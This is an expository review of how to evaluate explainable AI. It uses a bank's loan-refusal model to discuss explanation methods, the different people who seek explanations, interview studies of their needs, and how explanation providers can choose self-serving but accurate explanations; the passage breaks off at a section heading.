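# Evaluating explainable AI in context: who gives an explanation, who seeks it, and for what purpose and use case

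## What it means to explain an AI decision, and why the same explanation can succeed and fail

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. The need for such explanations predates the term. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s that used hand-written rules, already had a component for explaining its advice, as Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. Most systems today learn patterns from data instead, and often nobody, including the people who built them, can follow the calculation from input to output. An explanation then has to stand in for that calculation, and whether it does so well enough depends on who is asking.

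Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the risk that a loan applicant will fail to repay, and refuses anyone whose risk is above 20 percent. It refuses one applicant whose estimated risk is 24 percent. Four people ask why, and the bank's software gives each of them the same ranked list of inputs, with each input's weight in the score. Existing debt is first on the list, and a short credit history is second.

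- The applicant wants to know what to change, and cannot tell from the list how far the debt would have to fall, or whether paying it down would be enough.
- The loan officer, who works with the score and makes the final decision, can hold the top items against the file. If the applicant paid off that debt in March, the officer has grounds to overrule the score.
- The model validator, who checks independently whether the bank should be using the model at all, needs to know how it treats thousands of applicants, and the list covers one.
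- The developer, who built the model, gets a useful clue. A meaningless field near the top, such as an application number, would point to a fault in the training data.

People who work on lending models have reached a similar view. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, by Arya, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM (2019), works through a loan case and matches each person with a different method. The applicant gets factors to change, the loan officer gets similar past applicants, and a bank executive gets a simplified copy of the whole model. The pairings come from reasoning about what each person would want to do, not from an experiment. There is more direct evidence for the validator's complaint. The Bank of England's *Machine learning explainability in finance* found that explanations of a mortgage default model vary significantly between groups of loans, so one borrower's list is a poor guide to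 the next borrower's.

### The main forms of explanation

A ranked list of weights is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a share in the output. SHAP, one of the most common methods, divides the shares using a rule from game theory. It measures how much the prediction changes when an input is added to the calculation, and averages that change over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose the model has only two inputs and its average prediction is 10 percent. This applicant's debt alone would raise the prediction to 16 percent, the short credit history alone would raise it to 12, and the two together raise it to 24. Debt adds 6 points if it is added first and 12 if it is added second, so its share is 9. Credit history adds 2 or 8, so its share is 5. The shares add up to the 14-point difference between this applicant's prediction and the average. LIME,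 the other well-known method, fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for cases close to the applicant's and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. Either method yields a sentence like "Your debt added 9 points to your estimated risk."

The number of possible orders grows very quickly as inputs are added, so SHAP software usually approximates. Martens and colleagues point out that two runs with different random seeds can produce different sets of "important" inputs for the same applicant, and different methods can also disagree.

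A counterfactual explanation describes how the input would have had to differ to change the output, for example, "With $200 more income you would have got the loan." Martens and colleagues compare this sentence with a SHAP list of a hundred inputs and judge the list unnecessary for a rejected applicant. A drawback of the counterfactual is that it can reveal the bank's threshold.

An example-based explanation shows comparable cases: "Of the five past borrowers whose files look most like this one, three stopped paying." *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an IBM demonstration that gives the loan officer this kind of comparison, including whether each earlier customer repaid.

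Global documentation describes the system as a whole: "The bank trained this model on personal loans and does not use it for business lending." Sometimes people ask for this kind of explanation. Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis. The clinicians were not interested in the cause of a given case, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause. They wanted to know what data the model used, how its makers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support.

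Explanations in any of these forms can be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as this refusal, while a global explanation accounts for the system's behaviour as a whole. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest that someone who needs a decision justified wants a local explanation, and that someone looking for bias wants a global one. These two people correspond roughly to the applicant and the validator.

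The other distinction is where the explanation comes from. Some models can be read directly. With a small decision tree, the officer can follow the branches from debt to refusal. When people cannot read a model, someone has to run a second algorithm afterward, such as SHAP or LIME, to produce a post-hoc explanation. Because that explanation can misrepresent the model, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer readable models where they are feasible. For many modern systems, including large language models, nobody yet knows how to build a readable equivalent. Pinto and Paquette (2024) argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that even readable models need interpretation, since someone has to say what a linear model's coefficients mean and how they interact.

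### An explanation fills a gap

One psychological account of why the same answer can satisfy the developer and fail the applicant is that an explanation closes a gap between what someone understands and what they need to understand. Experiments have found that such gaps prompt both children and adults to seek explanations, according to *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker Apps*. Drawing on the psychologists Frank Keil and Tania Lombrozo, *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) says that people who notice a gap fill it with new information, rely on someone else's understanding, or decide that it does not matter. The loan officer routinely relies on the validator's understanding of how the model combines its inputs.

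The wording of a question rarely shows what the person asking it needs to know. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review of more than 250 social science publications, reports that most scholars take why-questions to be contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another that they had expected. "Why did you refuse me?" may mean "rather than approve me", "when you approved my colleague on the same salary", or "when you approved me last year". Each version needs a different answer. The SHAP list compares the applicant's prediction with the average prediction, which is not a comparison the applicant asked for.

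Doshi-Velez and Kim instead trace the need for explanation to gaps in how engineers state the problem. A bank can specify "predict default" exactly, but it cannot list every way a credit model might discriminate, so people need explanations to catch what the specification left out. They see no need for an explanation when nothing important is missing, as with software that sorts mail by postal code.

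In *What Understanding Is For*, Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of research on reading comprehension to argue that it makes sense to ask whether understanding is adequate for its purpose, but not whether it is complete. No mind could grasp a complete causal account. For example, an applicant can understand a refusal well enough to reapply without knowing what a decision tree is.

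The four parts of an explanation's context follow fairly directly from this. The gap starts from what a particular person already knows, so an evaluator has to know the seeker, the person or body that wants the explanation. It ends at what the seeker must be able to do, which is the purpose. The provider chooses the information that goes into the explanation, and can choose only from what they know and are willing to share. The use case, meaning the domain, decision, stakes, available time and data, limits what anyone can absorb or act on. For example, an officer with four minutes per file cannot use an explanation that would suit a discrimination lawyer with a week.

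Nyrup and Robinson reach a similar list from the philosophy of science. They define a system as explainable to the extent that a given explainer can convey information that lets a given audience draw the inferences needed for a given purpose. On their view, "explainable" has no definite meaning without an audience and a purpose. A bank may consider its refusal letters clear because few customers phone afterwards, while a consumer group considers the same letters useless because nobody can use them to contest a decision. Both may be right about the letters while disagreeing about what they are for.

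The loan example also illustrates some standard terms. The officer is the end user, who works directly with the output. The applicant is the affected person, because the bank uses the output to make a decision about them. Both are stakeholders, as are the validator, the developer, the bank's managers and its regulator. Any of them who receives an explanation is a recipient.

### Reasonable and convincing explanations

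An explanation is reasonable if it is true to the system and sufficient for a given seeker's purpose in a given use case. It is convincing if its recipient accepts it.

An explanation can easily be accepted without being true, because truth is not people's main reason for accepting one. *Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) summarises research in which usefulness and relevance count for more than the probability that the cited cause is the real one, and in which people disproportionately prefer simple explanations to likelier ones. Miller also notes that a provider who wants trust may do better with a less likely explanation that persuades. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) asks why, if trust were the only aim, surgeons should not be offered a hypnotising explanation. Nyrup and Robinson answer that misleading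 explanations depend on honest ones, much as lies work only because people generally expect the truth.

Two of the credit examples in Martens and colleagues show how a convincing letter can fail. In one, the bank cites "employment stability", which the model does not use, so the explanation lacks faithfulness, meaning that it does not accurately reflect what the system did. In the other, the bank correctly tells a woman that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but leaves out that the model would also have approved her had she been a man. The letter may be barely adequate for planning her next application, but it is worthless for challenging discrimination, and she has no way of noticing the omission.

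Explanations more commonly fail by being true but insufficient. Schmude and colleagues cite a large survey experiment on an automated financial adviser in which SHAP explanations neither increased users' understanding nor helped them trust the system appropriately. An explanation can also be faithful to the model but seem absurd to everyone, for example if the model treats larger savings as a sign of risk. The officer will dismiss such an explanation, but the developer needs to see it because, as Pinto and Paquette note, a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence that something is wrong with the model.

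Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, holds that explanations of many machine learning models cannot meet a strict truth requirement, and accepts approximations that produce understanding. Pinto and Paquette concede that faithfulness need not be perfect but want a high minimum. A workable compromise is to ask whether the error would mislead the seeker in what they are trying to do. Rounding a required $187 up to $200 costs the applicant very little, but naming an input that the model ignores could waste a year of their effort.

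### Three levels of evaluation

Whether an explanation is sufficient depends partly on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the ways of judging sufficiency into three levels, by how close each comes to real use.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real people doing the real task. For example, loan officers decide applications with and without the explanation, and the evaluator counts how many errors they catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well the officers do when another person writes the explanation. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they test what the bank cares about, which is whether the explanation helps its officers catch errors.

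Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people doing a simplified task. Volunteers with no lending experience might read a loan application and an explanation, then predict the model's output or name the change that would reverse it. They might also pick the better of two explanations, though that comes close to measuring which is more convincing.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, a computer scores some formal property of the explanation, such as how few inputs it mentions, without involving people. A short list of inputs therefore scores well whether or not any applicant can use it. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this approach most appropriate when studies with people have validated the type of model, when the method is immature, or when an experiment with people would be unethical.

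Pinto and Paquette observe that application-grounded studies, which involve real people, do not directly test faithfulness. An explanation might help officers make better decisions even if it misdescribes the model.

### Explanations that researchers built for themselves

In 2017 Miller, Howe and Sonenberg argued that researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. They borrowed the phrase "the inmates are running the asylum" from the software designer Alan Cooper, who had blamed bad software on programmers designing for programmers. They acknowledged that their evidence was slight. Of the 17 papers on the topic in one workshop's reading list, four cited relevant social science and one built a model on it.

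Larger counts have since supported them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI and identified 128, or 0.7 percent, that tested an explanation on people. They searched titles and abstracts for particular phrases, so they will have missed studies that used other wording, but even ten times as many would be 7 percent. Some of the tests they found amounted to a yes-or-no question about whether something was explainable.

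Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to record the claims of 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. User studies appeared in 11 percent of the papers, while 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness and 77 percent proposed a new method. The count excluded conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. So researchers now often say they check whether an explanation is true to the model, but they still seldom check whether it helps the person who asked for it. The same team found a similar pattern in practice when it surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 12 percent had run a user study, and 44 percent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. A bank that picks a popular method will probably have to test it with loan applicants itself.

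## Identifying who seeks the explanation

A bank must identify who needs its explanations before it can test them on the right people. The obvious ones are the applicant, the loan officer, the validator and the developer. Others may also need to know why the model gave a particular score, such as the bank's lawyer defending a refusal, a manager deciding whether to keep paying for the software, or an ombudsman settling a complaint. An evaluator can list these people in six steps.

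1. Write down every decision that the model's output affects, including the ones nobody announces, such as the interest rate.
2. For each decision, name the people who build the model, run it, decide with it, live with the result, supplied its training data or check it.
3. Describe what each of them knows and what they are trying to do.
4. Interview some of them, and correct the descriptions.
5. Note who will have to explain the output to someone else, and make sure that other person is on the list.
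6. Merge entries that turn out to have the same needs, and set a date for revising the list.

One line of research identifies people who seek explanations by their role, and another describes them by their knowledge and objectives. An evaluator needs both approaches, though researchers have sometimes treated them as alternatives. Roles are better for finding people, but knowledge and objectives are better for telling them apart.

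### Sorting seekers by role

The list of roles that best fits the loan case is in *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018), which defines six roles and uses a loan application as one of its examples.

| Role | In the loan case | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The bank's developers, or the outside company that built the model | To improve the model |
| Operator | Customer-facing staff who work with the score | To enter the right data and pass on useful information |
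| Executor | Senior staff who set the rules for using the score | To make good decisions |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | To find out why, and perhaps challenge or change the decision |
| Data-subject | Past applicants whose records trained the model | To know how their data affects decisions about other people |
| Examiner | The financial regulator and the ombudsman | To audit or investigate the system |

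The list is useful mainly because it includes people who never use the software. Past borrowers may not know that the bank trained a model on their records, and some would object if they did. A borrower who asks the bank to delete a record may also want to know whether the deletion will affect the model. If the model is a neural network, deleting the record has no effect on it until the bank retrains it.

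Job titles are a poor guide to these roles. Tomsett and colleagues treat the customer-facing employee as an operator who communicates a decision, because senior staff have already set the rule behind it. At a bank where the loan officer can overrule the score, the officer is also an executor, and needs grounds for overruling it as well as an explanation for the applicant. So the evaluator has to ask who can change the outcome, which can be hard to settle. For a system that advises doctors, Tomsett and colleagues debated whether the executor was the doctor or the patient.

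Later lists of people who seek explanations are shorter. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) distinguishes model builders, breakers and consumers. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) uses developers, operators, validators and subjects, and rates each group's knowledge of the domain and of the technology as low, medium or high. It rates the applicant low on both and the validator medium on both.

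An evaluator can infer quite a lot about a loan applicant from their role as decision-subject. The applicant lives with the decision and may want to challenge it. Their interests can also conflict with the bank's, since the bank may worry that applicants who understand the model will game it. But decision-subjects differ in what they already know and in why they want an explanation. One may be a retired accountant and another a teenager applying for a first loan, and either may want to reapply in six months or suspect discrimination.

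Tomsett and colleagues group safety testers, auditors and forensic investigators as examiners, although they acknowledge that the work differs. A validator who checks a model before launch looks at outputs it might produce. An ombudsman investigating a bank's refusal from two years ago needs the explanation as it stood on that day, so the bank must have stored it or be able to reproduce it exactly. An evaluator who specifies only "examiner" could easily plan for one of these people and forget the other.

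Tomsett and colleagues defined the roles by discussing scenarios and reading earlier work, and they call the result a first draft. Their table of what people in each role want is a reasonable starting guess, but it is not evidence of what bank staff or applicants would say they want.

### Sorting seekers by knowledge and objective

In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object that role labels mix up what a person knows with what that person needs. For example, an auditor may want the same case-by-case detail as a developer but lack the developer's training. Suresh and colleagues also object to novice-to-expert scales because these ignore what people have learned from experience. They propose describing knowledge and needs separately.

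They distinguish three kinds of knowledge:

- Formal knowledge is theory, which people acquire through long education.
- Instrumental knowledge is the ability to apply theory with tools, which people learn by practice.
- Personal knowledge comes from living and working in a particular setting. It includes memories and values, and is hard to write down.

Each of the three kinds of knowledge can concern machine learning, the data domain (here, lending and personal finance) or the "milieu", meaning the surroundings in which people encounter the system. The milieu includes the bank branch and the history of discrimination in lending. The three kinds and three settings make nine combinations, and one person can have several.

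Needs have three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it, which Suresh and colleagues consider too broad for anyone to accomplish directly. Below them are seven objectives: improving the model, ensuring compliance, deciding how to act on an output, justifying an action to others, finding out how one's data is used, learning about the domain, and contesting a decision. At the bottom are five tasks:

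- judging whether a given prediction is reliable
- detecting mistaken, discriminatory or arbitrary behaviour
- finding out what information the model uses
- seeing how different factors influence the output
- learning the model's strengths and limitations

One task can serve several objectives. Detecting discrimination, for example, helps an applicant contest a refusal and helps a validator ensure compliance.

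Suresh and colleagues describe a mortgage applicant in a redlined neighbourhood, where lenders have historically refused to lend, often because of the residents' race. The applicant knows little about machine learning or credit theory and wants to contest the refusal. A counterfactual such as "$3,000 more income would have got you the loan" puts the burden of change on the applicant. Evidence that the model behaves arbitrarily or discriminates would give the applicant grounds to challenge the refusal. The applicant also has personal knowledge that the bank may lack, for instance that the two late payments on file date from the month an employer failed to pay its staff. Dhar and colleagues' "low" ratings do not account for this knowledge.

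For the validator, an evaluator might list formal knowledge of statistics and credit risk, instrumental knowledge of testing software, and the objective of ensuring compliance. Gaps in the validator's knowledge also matter. A validator who knows little about the milieu could miss that the model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, and may need an explanation that includes the relevant history.

Suresh and colleagues also used their categories to code 58 papers about interpretability. Only 4 mentioned people with formal knowledge of the milieu, such as ethicists, while 23 mentioned people with instrumental knowledge of machine learning. Contesting a decision came up in 7 papers, while improving the model and justifying an action each came up in 21. The papers that discussed contesting mostly argued on legal grounds that people need to do it, and seldom offered a method to help them. An evaluator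 who copies a list of needs from the research literature is therefore likely to pay too little attention to the applicant's need to contest a decision.

The knowledge-based description leaves out a person's position, which roles record at least roughly. Suresh and colleagues discuss power at some length, but it is not one of their categories. An outside academic could match the bank's validator in knowledge, objective and tasks, yet only the validator can access the training data or delay the launch. An applicant and an activist may both want to contest the same refusal, but the applicant may be able to demand an answer from the bank when the activist cannot.

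The full scheme also takes a lot of work, because nine combinations of knowledge and seven objectives make 63 possible pairings before counting tasks. A sensible way to reduce this work is to begin with roles and split a role only where a difference in knowledge or objective would change the explanation. For example, an applicant who wants to reapply needs a separate entry from one who suspects discrimination. Two applicants who both want to reapply can probably share an entry, even if one of them once took a programming course.

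### What professionals said they needed

These typologies are based largely on reasoning and other people's papers. *Explainable AI: roles and stakeholders, desirements and challenges* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) instead draws on interviews with 18 professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviews were structured around seven questions, lasted 15 to 50 minutes and averaged 23 minutes. The interviewers asked participants, among other things, how someone had explained the system to them, what they needed to know to carry out their responsibilities, and when more knowledge would have helped.

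All but two of the interviewees had held more than one role, according to the paper's description of its participants, though its results say that every one of them wore at least two "hats". Four described themselves as end users although their main job at the time was something else. An earlier version of the study, *The Stakeholder Playbook for Explaining AI Systems* (2021), called the concept of a stakeholder misleading and recommended talking about roles instead. People in different roles also sometimes wanted the same thing, which is why the procedure ends by merging entries. End users and policy analysts, for example, might both need to understand edge cases, the unusual situations in which a system is close to the limits of its data.

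Many interviewees wanted access to a person more than a better display. One routinely bypassed the sales staff to sit next to the developer, where it was easier to ask "dumb questions" and work slowly through examples. Others found help through professional networks, and one had learned more from YouTube than from anyone. So a seeker's entry should include whom that person can ask. A loan officer who can phone the developer may manage with a much simpler explanation than one who cannot.

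They also needed to know how the system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Trainers in particular had to teach others to notice when a system was approaching an edge case. The loan officer, for example, might need to know that the model was trained on few self-employed applicants with irregular income. People asked about data more often than about the model's inner workings. They wanted to know what data the developers had used and whether it matched the cases at hand.

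Hoffman and colleagues were most surprised that only about half of the interviewees said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they were getting. Three said explicitly that they wanted to know how the AI worked, and one said they did not need explanations at all. Some were content to rely on developers they trusted, and others preferred to experiment with the system. The interviewers had begun by discussing the idea that different stakeholders might have particular needs for explanation, which should, if anything, have encouraged people to report such needs. However, 11 of the 18 said that they or others sometimes have to dig into the technical details. Many professionals therefore seem to want explanations only on some occasions. An evaluator should accept it when people say they need no explanation, and then ask about the last time the system behaved unexpectedly.

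Applying the one-half figure to loan applicants would be a mistake. Sixteen of the interviewees were men, and all were mid-career or senior and had postgraduate degrees. The researchers found them through their own contacts, and many had worked with military or intelligence systems. None was listed as someone whose own loan, job or benefit had depended on a system's output. A senior analyst who can call an engineer may be far more comfortable without an explanation than someone who has just been denied a mortgage. Hoffman and colleagues describe their results as a first pass and say that other researchers might have drawn different themes from the transcripts.

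The team turned the interviews into a Stakeholder Playbook, a checklist for people who design explanations. Its nine entries cover legal professionals, procurement staff, program managers and team leads, developers, system integrators, trainers, system evaluators, policy makers, and end users. Most entries list what the group wants explained and which people or information it needs access to, and a few add cautions. Procurement staff, for instance, want an analysis of whether the model suits the data it will process in operation, and they want vendors who do not "dumb things down". System evaluators need to reach the developers when the system behaves bizarrely. One caution is that end users sometimes do not care how the system works.

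A bank could use the Playbook to check whether it has overlooked its lawyers, its trainers or the people who buy its software. The Playbook does not include applicants, because none of its nine entries is for affected people.

### Seekers who pass explanations on

Thirteen of Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees talked about what other people needed to understand, and such remarks were more common than remarks about their own needs. Lawyers had to explain systems to clients, and trainers to trainees. One analyst who briefed a commander disliked having to give an answer and say, in effect, that nobody knew how the system had produced it.

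People sometimes seek an explanation so that they can give one to someone else. Suresh and colleagues cite an interview in which a bank's head of AI described having to justify automated credit evaluations to customers. They also cite doctors who wanted to know which clinically relevant information a model had used, so that they could understand the prediction themselves and then explain it to patients.

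Someone who has to pass an explanation on to another person needs to understand the output and be able to explain it. A loan officer may read a SHAP chart correctly and still be unable to explain it in a way the applicant can use. The officer must also be ready for follow-up questions, which a fixed printout may not answer. The applicant may then have to explain the refusal to a spouse or a debt adviser.

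It helps to write these links down as a chain, for example from developer to validator to credit committee, or from model to officer to applicant, so that the evaluator can check whether the explanation works for its final recipient. If the officer scores well on a comprehension test but the applicant leaves the branch wrongly believing that a pay rise alone would secure approval, the explanation has failed the applicant.

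### Seekers whom researchers have forgotten

The list of people who seek explanations grows when a bank buys its system from another company, which may have built it on a third company's model. In *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Corti and colleagues (2024) interviewed 71 people at 10 private organisations that develop or use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to Balayn and colleagues, earlier research concentrated on AI developers and end users and largely left out other groups, such as legal teams and product managers.

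They illustrate the gap with three organisations. A researcher at one company chooses a model trained by another. The first company's legal team then has to ask how the supplier collected its data, whether it respected licences, and how it treated the workers who labelled the data. A customer's quality team has to inspect explanations of the outputs to decide whether the product is good enough. None of these people is asking why an applicant was refused, so an evaluator who starts with that question will probably miss them.

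About 53 percent of the interviewees mentioned needing to know the design decisions behind the LLM, 47 percent the system's rationale for an output, and 22 percent the model's limits. Only 2 percent mentioned a confidence score for each output. These figures reflect what people thought to mention, which can differ from what they need. Several people who deployed AI systems admitted that they did not know what harms the systems might cause and so could not ask about them. A quality team knew it had to learn about the end users to check for social bias, but could not reach them from its place in the supply chain. Balayn and colleagues conclude that stated needs alone are not enough to decide what organisations should have to explain.

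In their interviews, developers brought up customers' data access rights when they talked about their work, but not when they talked about explainability. Balayn and colleagues therefore recommend also studying people's information needs without using the words "explainability" and "transparency". For example, an evaluator could ask a loan officer to go through the last refusal that seemed wrong and note each point where information was missing, instead of asking what explanations would be helpful.

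The sample leans heavily towards people who make these systems. *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) also reports on 71 interviews, apparently the same ones, although it gives the number of organisations as 12. Of the 71 people, 48 worked for LLM providers. Ten had legal or risk roles and nine were product managers. The team started recruiting from its own professional network. The study was designed to find neglected stakeholders and included end users, but its list of participants has no category for people affected by a decision, and it did not reach the bank's customers.

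### People who do not know that a system decided about them

A refused applicant knows that there was a decision, but others affected by the risk estimate do not. In Tomsett and colleagues' loan scenario, the lender may use the estimate to set the amount, interest rate and other terms, as well as to refuse a loan. Someone who is approved at 9 percent, and doesn't know that a slightly lower risk score would have meant 7 percent, has no reason to ask for an explanation. If the bank also uses the score to choose who receives loan offers, it affects people who have never applied.

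These people will not come forward, so the evaluator starts from the model's output to find them. The evaluator asks the bank's technical staff which other systems, letters and price lists use the score, and traces each one to the people it affects. The evaluator can then use the bank's records to select a few people for every outcome: refused, approved on worse terms, given a lower limit, or never sent an offer. Inviting them to an interview means telling them that a model played a part, whether or not the law already required the bank to do so. Where the bank has no contact details, the evaluator may be able to reach people through debt advisers, consumer groups and complaint files, though people who complain are unlikely to be typical.

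People who have never thought about an AI system can't easily say what they want explained. Schmude and colleagues found a better approach for people new to AI. They presented two systems, one for predicting employment and one for monitoring health, and asked participants to decide whether the systems should be adopted. Participants could ask any questions they liked, and the researchers answered aloud. The researchers then compiled the questions into a catalogue covering the systems' data, context, use and specifications. A bank could adapt this by asking people whether they would let its model assess their own application.

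Participants' questions depended partly on the risks and benefits they already had in mind. Someone who assumes that the computer just compares salary with debt will not ask about postcodes. The evaluator should record such assumptions next to the questions, and should not take a short list of questions as a sign that the person needs little explanation.

### Common errors and how to spot them

Treating all users as one group is the easiest error to find. The evaluation plan includes a requirement such as "users should understand the output", and the results contain a single average for everyone. Suresh and colleagues point out that doctors, patients and other medical staff could all be end users of the same tool, with significantly different needs. Replacing each "user" in the plan with a particular person and task usually exposes the problem. For example, it makes sense to require that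 a loan officer understand the output well enough to overrule it, but not to require this of the applicant.

Evaluators also treat roles as fixed, listing each person once and leaving the list unchanged after launch. A loan officer may want to know what the score means in the first week, but after a thousand files may only want to know when it is likely to be wrong. Suresh and colleagues expect needs to change in this way even when the role stays the same, and the Playbook warns that end users need further explanation when the data or the working environment changes. People also switch roles, as in Dhar and colleagues' example of a developer who acts as a validator during an audit. That person needs two entries on the list, because finding a bug and judging whether the model is fit for use are different jobs.

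It is harder to notice when developers have stood in for everyone else, because the list can look complete. The signs are needs written in technical language ("the applicant requires feature importances"), pilot tests on colleagues, and no record of a conversation with an applicant. Asking other staff does little to fix this. Four of Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees said that some other group did not need a particular kind of explanation, and the study did not then ask those groups. A simple check is to write the name of the person who stated each need next to it. If every need listed for the applicant came from the data science team, the evaluator still has to talk to applicants.

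## Identifying who gives the explanation and what they stand to gain

A bank that refuses a loan applicant also decides how to explain the refusal. Its developers choose an explanation method and its settings, its compliance staff shorten the result to fit in a letter, and its loan officer answers follow-up questions. All of them are explanation providers. An evaluator who tests only the finished letter cannot see which other explanations they could have given.

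Providers also choose what to omit. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) argues that explanations of AI mostly describe mechanism, such as how a model weighs its inputs, and neglect what the system is for and which norms guide its use. In the loan case, the refusal depends as much on the bank's 20 percent limit as on the applicant's 24 percent estimate. People at the bank chose that limit, and a list of input weights won't include it. An applicant who hears only about debt and credit history may conclude that a computer worked out the answer.

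### Shared and opposed interests

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes settings by whether the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing. In a cooperative setting, they do. Developers debugging their own model and scientists looking for patterns in data both want the most informative explanation they can get. A company that builds a skin cancer system with the doctors who will use it also wants its explanations to help those doctors.

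In an adversarial setting, the party giving an explanation and the party receiving it have opposed interests. Bordt and colleagues' examples include loan and job applications, university admissions, bail and sentencing. If a refused loan applicant could use an explanation to show discrimination, the bank has a reason to prefer one that gives the applicant nothing to use.

Bordt and colleagues point out that people have an incentive to explain themselves correctly when others can check what they say and will come back with more questions. A bank may therefore take more care over what it tells a regulator, who can check the answer and ask again, than over what it tells a refused applicant, who usually asks once and cannot check.

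The same two parties can share interests for one purpose and have opposed interests for another. The bank earns nothing by refusing people who would repay, so it has some reason to help an applicant who wants to reapply. But if she asks whether the model treats women differently, she is asking the bank for evidence against itself. Interests in medical settings can also change after a patient comes to harm, when the hospital and the software company may each want an explanation that blames the other. An evaluator should therefore classify each purpose on the list of seekers separately, by asking what the provider would lose if the explanation revealed a fault.

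### Why the provider has room to choose

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations cannot support a right to contest a decision when interests are opposed. They start from the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. The model combines all its inputs in one calculation, and responsibility for the output can be divided among them in several defensible ways. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods each divide it differently.

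To show how much the choice of explanation method matters, Bordt and colleagues trained a model on Adult-Income, a dataset drawn from the 1994 US census. The model used 12 facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000, and was right 87 percent of the time. The researchers then explained the same prediction about the same person with four methods: two versions of SHAP, LIME, and attributions from a counterfactual method called DiCE. The results differed markedly. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while DiCE attributed the largest share to capital gains. The researchers also ran the comparison for the first six people in the test data, so the disagreement does not depend on one unusual person.

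Bordt and colleagues accept that the four methods measure different things and so do not contradict each other. Their point is that this lets the provider choose what to measure.

Counterfactual explanations leave the explainer at least as much choice. In the German Credit dataset, which has 20 facts about each borrower, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every individual. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, compared several counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One algorithm changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and another changed only the applicant's other investments. A third changed all 14 inputs, including the applicant's sex, and a fourth found no counterfactual. An applicant given only the first explanation would open an account without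 learning that changing their other investments could also have reversed the decision.

Even with a single method, the provider has to choose settings, such as the group SHAP compares the applicant with. In the earlier two-input example, that group was all applicants, and SHAP gave debt 9 points and credit history 5. If the bank instead compares the applicant with people who have the same debt but are otherwise typical, debt no longer distinguishes the applicant, and credit history receives all 8 points between the group's average of 16 percent and the applicant's 24 percent. Both explanations are correct, but an applicant given the first would pay down a loan, while an applicant given the second would wait for a longer credit record.

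Outsiders often cannot tell whether a provider has taken advantage of this freedom. Tests can rule out an explanation method that ignores the model, but they cannot show which of two plausible explanations is more correct, because there is no correct answer to compare them against. A code review might catch deliberate tampering, but it is much harder to object when a bank has simply chosen one accurate model over another.

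A plausible explanation is also poor evidence that the model works. Bordt and colleagues trained one model on breast cancer data and another on the same data with randomly assigned diagnoses. The first was 96 percent accurate and the second 36 percent, yet their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that when interests are opposed, explanations of this kind are either trivial or harmful. The applicant needs a true account of the decision to contest it, but the bank can choose one of many defensible accounts that gives no grounds for complaint. At worst, the explanation leads the applicant to believe that the decision was objective.

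The experiments support the early steps of this argument well. They used small public datasets and standard software, and disagreement appeared without anyone trying to produce it. The experiments do not show how often banks exploit the latitude, because Bordt and colleagues did not study explanations that banks had sent to customers.

### What a provider could gain

Goethals and colleagues list three main reasons a provider might choose an explanation for its own benefit: to reduce its liability, to act on its own beliefs, and to raise its profits. The most studied example is "fairwashing", or making an unfair model look fair. Someone the model has unfairly refused then loses the chance to contest the refusal. A provider may also want to avoid blame for a model that simply performs poorly.

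They focus on providers who choose among technically correct explanations without altering the model or inventing reasons. An evaluator who checks only whether an explanation is true will therefore miss the problem. The evaluator also has to ask which other true explanations were available and whether one would have served the applicant better.

A poor choice of explanation may be accidental. Goethals and colleagues cite research in which most developers settled disagreements between methods by arbitrary rules of thumb, such as personal preference. Goethals and colleagues exclude accidental choices, but an evaluator should include them because the applicant is just as badly off either way. Including them also makes the evaluator's job easier, since the evaluator doesn't have to prove bad faith.

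Goethals and colleagues mention that having many explanations can even help a loan applicant if the bank shares several. Someone who learns that either a smaller loan or a lower debt would have led to approval can choose the easier change, and depends less on the bank's guess about what is feasible.

### Four replies to the argument

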